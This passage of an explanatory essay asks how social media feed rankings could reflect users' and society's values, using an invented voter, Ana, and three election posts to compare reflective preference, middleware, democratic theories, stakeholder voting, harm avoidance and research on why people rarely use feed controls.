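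Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, use a fuller standard, which is what people would choose with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. By that standard, Ana's feed would no longer include the post with the wrong date or most of the insults. It would probably keep the post about the polling station, even though she asked for fewer angry posts.

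Nobody can observe what Ana would choose under those conditions. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a phrase such as "full information" has no definite meaning until someone decides what information counts. A platform could decide what Ana ought to care about and present that as her considered view. Ana may also have no settled view to discover, since people form some preferences only when asked.

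### What she chooses for herself

The social network Bluesky lets anyone build feeds and lets users pick among them. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) describes the goal as "an open and diverse marketplace of algorithms".

Brown describes a wider version called middleware, in which independent services rank the posts on existing platforms. For instance, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has suggested a filter run by a group of universities, which would vouch for the reliability of sources.

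The strongest argument for choice is that it would limit the power of the few owners who now decide what billions of people see. Lazar and colleagues warn that this power invites arbitrary interventions in public debate. If there were competing rankings, no owner could intervene alone, and nobody would have to decide what is good for Ana. But they report that middleware has largely stalled because platforms will not share the behavioural data it needs. They propose that a personal AI agent could instead gather posts from many sites and compare them with goals Ana has described in her own words.

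A marketplace doesn't determine what to show people who never choose. Most people keep the default, so somebody still has to pick it. If Ana does choose, the result depends on the provider. A filter for calm politics would hide the insult but also the polling station post, which a feed run by activists might put first. Her choice also doesn't protect the people insulted in the posts.

### What a democracy needs

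Ana may want to live in a country where opponents can argue productively, but she can't express that wish through her clicks. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) therefore starts from theories of democracy and asks what a news recommender should do under each.

In the liberal theory, citizens decide what they need to know. A feed of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if people freely choose it, though recommendations might reasonably change near an election. In participatory theories, citizens should take an active part in politics, so a recommender might nudge a celebrity-news reader towards political stories. In deliberative theories, people must encounter views that challenge their own, and personalisation can help because different people need different challenges. Helberger also briefly discusses critical theories, which draw attention to people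 whom the powerful ignore.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, turned these theories into measurements. The table applies its approach to an invented issue on which 80% of the available articles express one opinion and 20% express another.

| Theory | Mix of opinions in the feed | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Whatever suits the reader | Whatever suits the reader |
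| Participatory | 80% and 20% | Some emotion, but nothing extreme |
| Deliberative | 50% and 50% | Impartial |
| Critical | 20% and 80% | Emotional and provocative |

One of their measures, "activation", compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with its strength in all the available ones:

activation = (average for recommended articles − average for available articles) ÷ 2

If the average is 0.6 for the feed and 0.4 for the supply, activation is 0.1, which means the feed is more emotional than the supply. An editor who held the deliberative theory would try to lower activation, and one who held the critical theory would try to raise it. The measure doesn't capture whether the emotion is justified, so the insult and the polling station post could get the same score.

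The main difficulty with this answer is therefore that democratic values don't determine a single way to treat the polling station post. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of theory to each media company, which seems reasonable for a newspaper because its readers can buy a different one. It is harder to accept for a platform where much of a country argues, especially three weeks before an election.

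### What the people affected could agree on

*Beyond Personalization* (2019) observes that commercial recommenders often have separate "business rules" for inserting items that serve someone other than the user. It treats these rules as normal because recommenders serve several goals at once. The ideal is to "create value in parallel for all involved stakeholders", a phrase quoted in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025). A bargain is attractive because it counts people besides Ana who have something at stake, including the villagers and the voters whom the first post insults.

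The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues describes a working example at a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped build models of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to allocate deliveries. The designers reported that the new algorithm distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

The service used a Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its position. With three options, a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Here is an invented vote on feeds like Ana's:

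| | Keep the present ranking | Demote insults | Demote all angry posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Political creators | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The platform | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People whom the posts insult | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Demoting insults wins. But if the organisers leave out the people whom the posts insult, and count activists and publishers as two groups of creators who rank the options the same way, the present ranking wins by 6 points to 5, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that, in theory, every person on Earth could count as an indirect stakeholder, and that researchers decide at their own discretion who gets priority.

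### What nobody should have to suffer

The least demanding answer is a duty to avoid serious harm, which is close to the weak conclusion described earlier and to what regulators mostly try to enforce. Its advantage is that people who disagree about the good life can still agree that nobody should miss the chance to vote because a post gave the wrong election date. The platform would remove that post and leave the rest of Ana's feed alone.

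However, this answer gives no reason to rank the polling station post above the insult. One insult does Ana no serious harm, and it is unclear how many would. Stray and colleagues also point out in their 2022 synthesis that a widely used set of principles in medical ethics includes doing good, justice and respect for autonomy as well as avoiding harm.

The table shows what would probably happen to each post under the five answers.

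| Answer | Insult | Polling station | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective preference | Mostly removed | Kept | Removed |
| User's choice | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |
| Democratic values | Demoted under the deliberative theory | Demoted or promoted, depending on the theory | Removed |
| Bargain | Depends on who votes | Depends on who votes | Probably removed |
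| Avoiding serious harm | Kept | Kept | Removed |

A platform could therefore act against false voting information without first settling whose values to follow, but it could not do the same with anger. Taking Ana's request literally would hide the post she has most reason to see.

### Whether alignment is paternalism

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes unjustified paternalism as giving people the options one thinks best for them without adequate justification. By that definition, removing insults from Ana's feed is not paternalistic, because she asked for fewer. Paternalism is a stronger objection to a recommender that pushes politics on someone who wants celebrity news, or to a platform that overrides a clear request based on a guess about what the user would want on reflection.

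*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone might be glad if a feed got them interested in chess but object if it made them angrier. This is a good approach for people who have meta-preferences and can state them, but it does not settle what to do when a person with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos.

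Following requests too closely also has a drawback. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian themes. If the services had offered only what she asked for, she might never have seen them. People can also draw false conclusions about themselves from recommendations based on, say, where they live, so Brown suggests that recommenders should explain which similarity a suggestion is based on.

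### Whether it gives operators a tool for censorship

Vendrov and Nixon warned that organisations with more control over a feed could use it to hide criticism of themselves. Even if nobody intends it, a system that avoids unpleasant emotions would suppress political positions that regularly cause them. This is unlikely to affect all sides equally, because people with a grievance have more reason to sound angry than people who are content. Helberger cites critics who, for this reason, want to escape "the muffling standard of civility".

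Platform owners already have the power to bury posts, but software that scores every post for anger makes that power easier to use and harder to notice. One safeguard is to let outsiders check the results. Vrijenhoek and colleagues think any system that promotes one type of voice should be fully transparent and open to audit. In Ana's country, an auditor could compare how much exposure insults and accurate complaints about voting had each lost. If both had fallen equally, the system would be muting justified anger.

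### Whether it shuts out dissent

A feed matched to someone's values may exclude people who disagree with them. The Twitter audit supports this worry, because reordering posts by stated preference mostly removed those by the user's political opponents. Helberger argues that a closed feed is not always bad for democracy, because it can help experts deepen their knowledge and give marginalised groups the confidence to speak out.

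Many people also value disagreement, but they cannot ask for it one post at a time. In *PILOT* (2025), ten people tried three sets of feed controls, and one participant wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their instructions. None of the controls let people set the overall mix of posts in their feed.

In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose feeds that show each opinion in proportion to the number of users who hold it. Such feeds could show Ana that most of her opponents are less extreme than the loudest ones, but they would also give very little exposure to a problem that affects only one village.

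### Whether a ranking could leave values out

Every ranking favours something, even a chronological one. This is the usual reply to critics who would prefer a ranking with no values in it. Lazar and colleagues note that in a chronological feed, newer posts can crowd out slightly older but more relevant ones, which makes conversation across time zones harder. Users also have to do their own sorting with crude tools, such as muting reposts.

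The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every kind of value judgement. Some ranking rules need far fewer judgements about content than others. A chronological feed treats Ana's three posts alike whichever party they attack, which no hostility classifier can guarantee. No ranking is neutral, but people who distrust a platform can reasonably ask for one simple enough to check.

### Asking people what they value

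Surveys are a cheap way to learn what people value, but the answers may be too vague to guide a ranking. For example, "fewer furious posts" could apply equally to an insult and a furious post about a polling station. Edelman and colleagues think this is a general problem. A list of preferences shows that someone ranks one thing above another but not whether the reason is a value, an impulse or social pressure. Written statements contain more information, but they are open to interpretation and tend to include slogans such as "Family Values".

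Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which set rules for what can count as a value and record the reasons behind it. The rules might allow only things that are part of living well, excluding those that are useful only for getting something else. They might also require that a value come from a real practice, hold up from several points of view, or improve on an earlier value in a way people can explain.

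One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about what they would pay attention to when making a hard decision. In one example, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The interview is meant to move people from labels such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice" to qualities such as whether the reply is kind and supportive. A similar interview might find that Ana pays attention to whether a political post gives her information she can act on. That standard would favor the polling station post over the insult, although both are angry.

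This partly answers an older criticism of value-sensitive design, a method for building stakeholders' values into technology. The criticism, quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), is that designers cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims" by asking stakeholders. But somebody still has to decide which statements are slogans, and a slogan can also be a serious political demand. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

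Discussion can reveal conflicts that a survey would miss. In the HERMES project, researchers at KInIT, a Slovak institute, worked with an e-commerce company. Participants rated 31 values, and the researchers used each group's top ten to write scenarios about conflicts between values. They then held three-hour workshops with industry representatives, outside stakeholders and technical staff. KInIT's *Project HERMES* reports that business participants stressed the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outsiders stressed users' well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could build into a system, such as transparency and accuracy. A value that is hard to measure could therefore be lost during development even if nobody argued against it.

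*D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (Kompan, 2026) presents a 23-item checklist based on the workshops and applies it to Booking.com and the Slovak bookseller Martinus. Neither company lets users edit what its system has learned about them. Some items need inside knowledge to assess, and nine of the Booking.com items have no yes-or-no answer.

*A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) used focus groups with 25 people to develop measures for digital archives. Shops and archives are easier places to start than politics, because people who disagree about book recommendations rarely see each other as a threat.

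Other proposals involve asking people regularly. The monthly summary that Vendrov and Nixon proposed could serve this purpose too. In 2021, Stray and colleagues suggested giving users time to think about such a summary, then asking how well it matched their goals. Cheng and colleagues propose a daily vote on temporary priorities, such as boosting local news. Near an election, such a vote would need limits, or a majority could use it to bury a minority's complaints.

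### Why few people use controls

Controls let people say what they want at any time, but most people rarely use them. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that, of about 7,600 people who could report unwanted video recommendations, some 60% had reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% fewer than one in 100. People also rarely use tools for limiting their time on a platform. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a review of company documents by a Georgetown University institute, found that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break.

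Effort is one reason. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) notes that people open feeds for entertainment, may not have clear preferences, and would have to keep updating their settings as their interests changed. Reporting a video also takes several taps, while skipping it takes one swipe.

Another reason is doubt that the controls work. A participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) tapped "not interested" less often after the platform kept suggesting somewhat similar posts. Stray and colleagues report in the 2022 synthesis that controls with no effect can still make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice when a control has a large effect. Asking people whether they like a control is therefore a poor test of whether it works. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that official audits in the EU checked whether recommender settings were available but not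 how users experienced them.

Companies may also have little incentive to offer controls that change much. According to KGI, TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. If a company applied the same limit to ranking controls, it would reject the controls that users with unwanted habits need most.

More controls may not help if people already have a simple control. When the ten participants in *PILOT* had every type of control available, nine used the buttons on individual posts and only four wrote a request in their own words. Feedback can also be careless. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), 44 of 146 participants failed a check for random clicking on the voting buttons.

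People could instead give the job to a person or community they trust, as some Bluesky users do when they subscribe to a feed that someone else maintains. A platform could also ask short questions when the answers would be useful. *Compass* (2026) tested this with eight people, using notifications in the feed about posts that might match their written preferences. When the system had low confidence in a match, people gave usable feedback 33.7% of the time, far more often than when it had high confidence. The sample is too small to predict how millions would respond, but the result suggests that people who rarely use today's controls may still have feedback to give.
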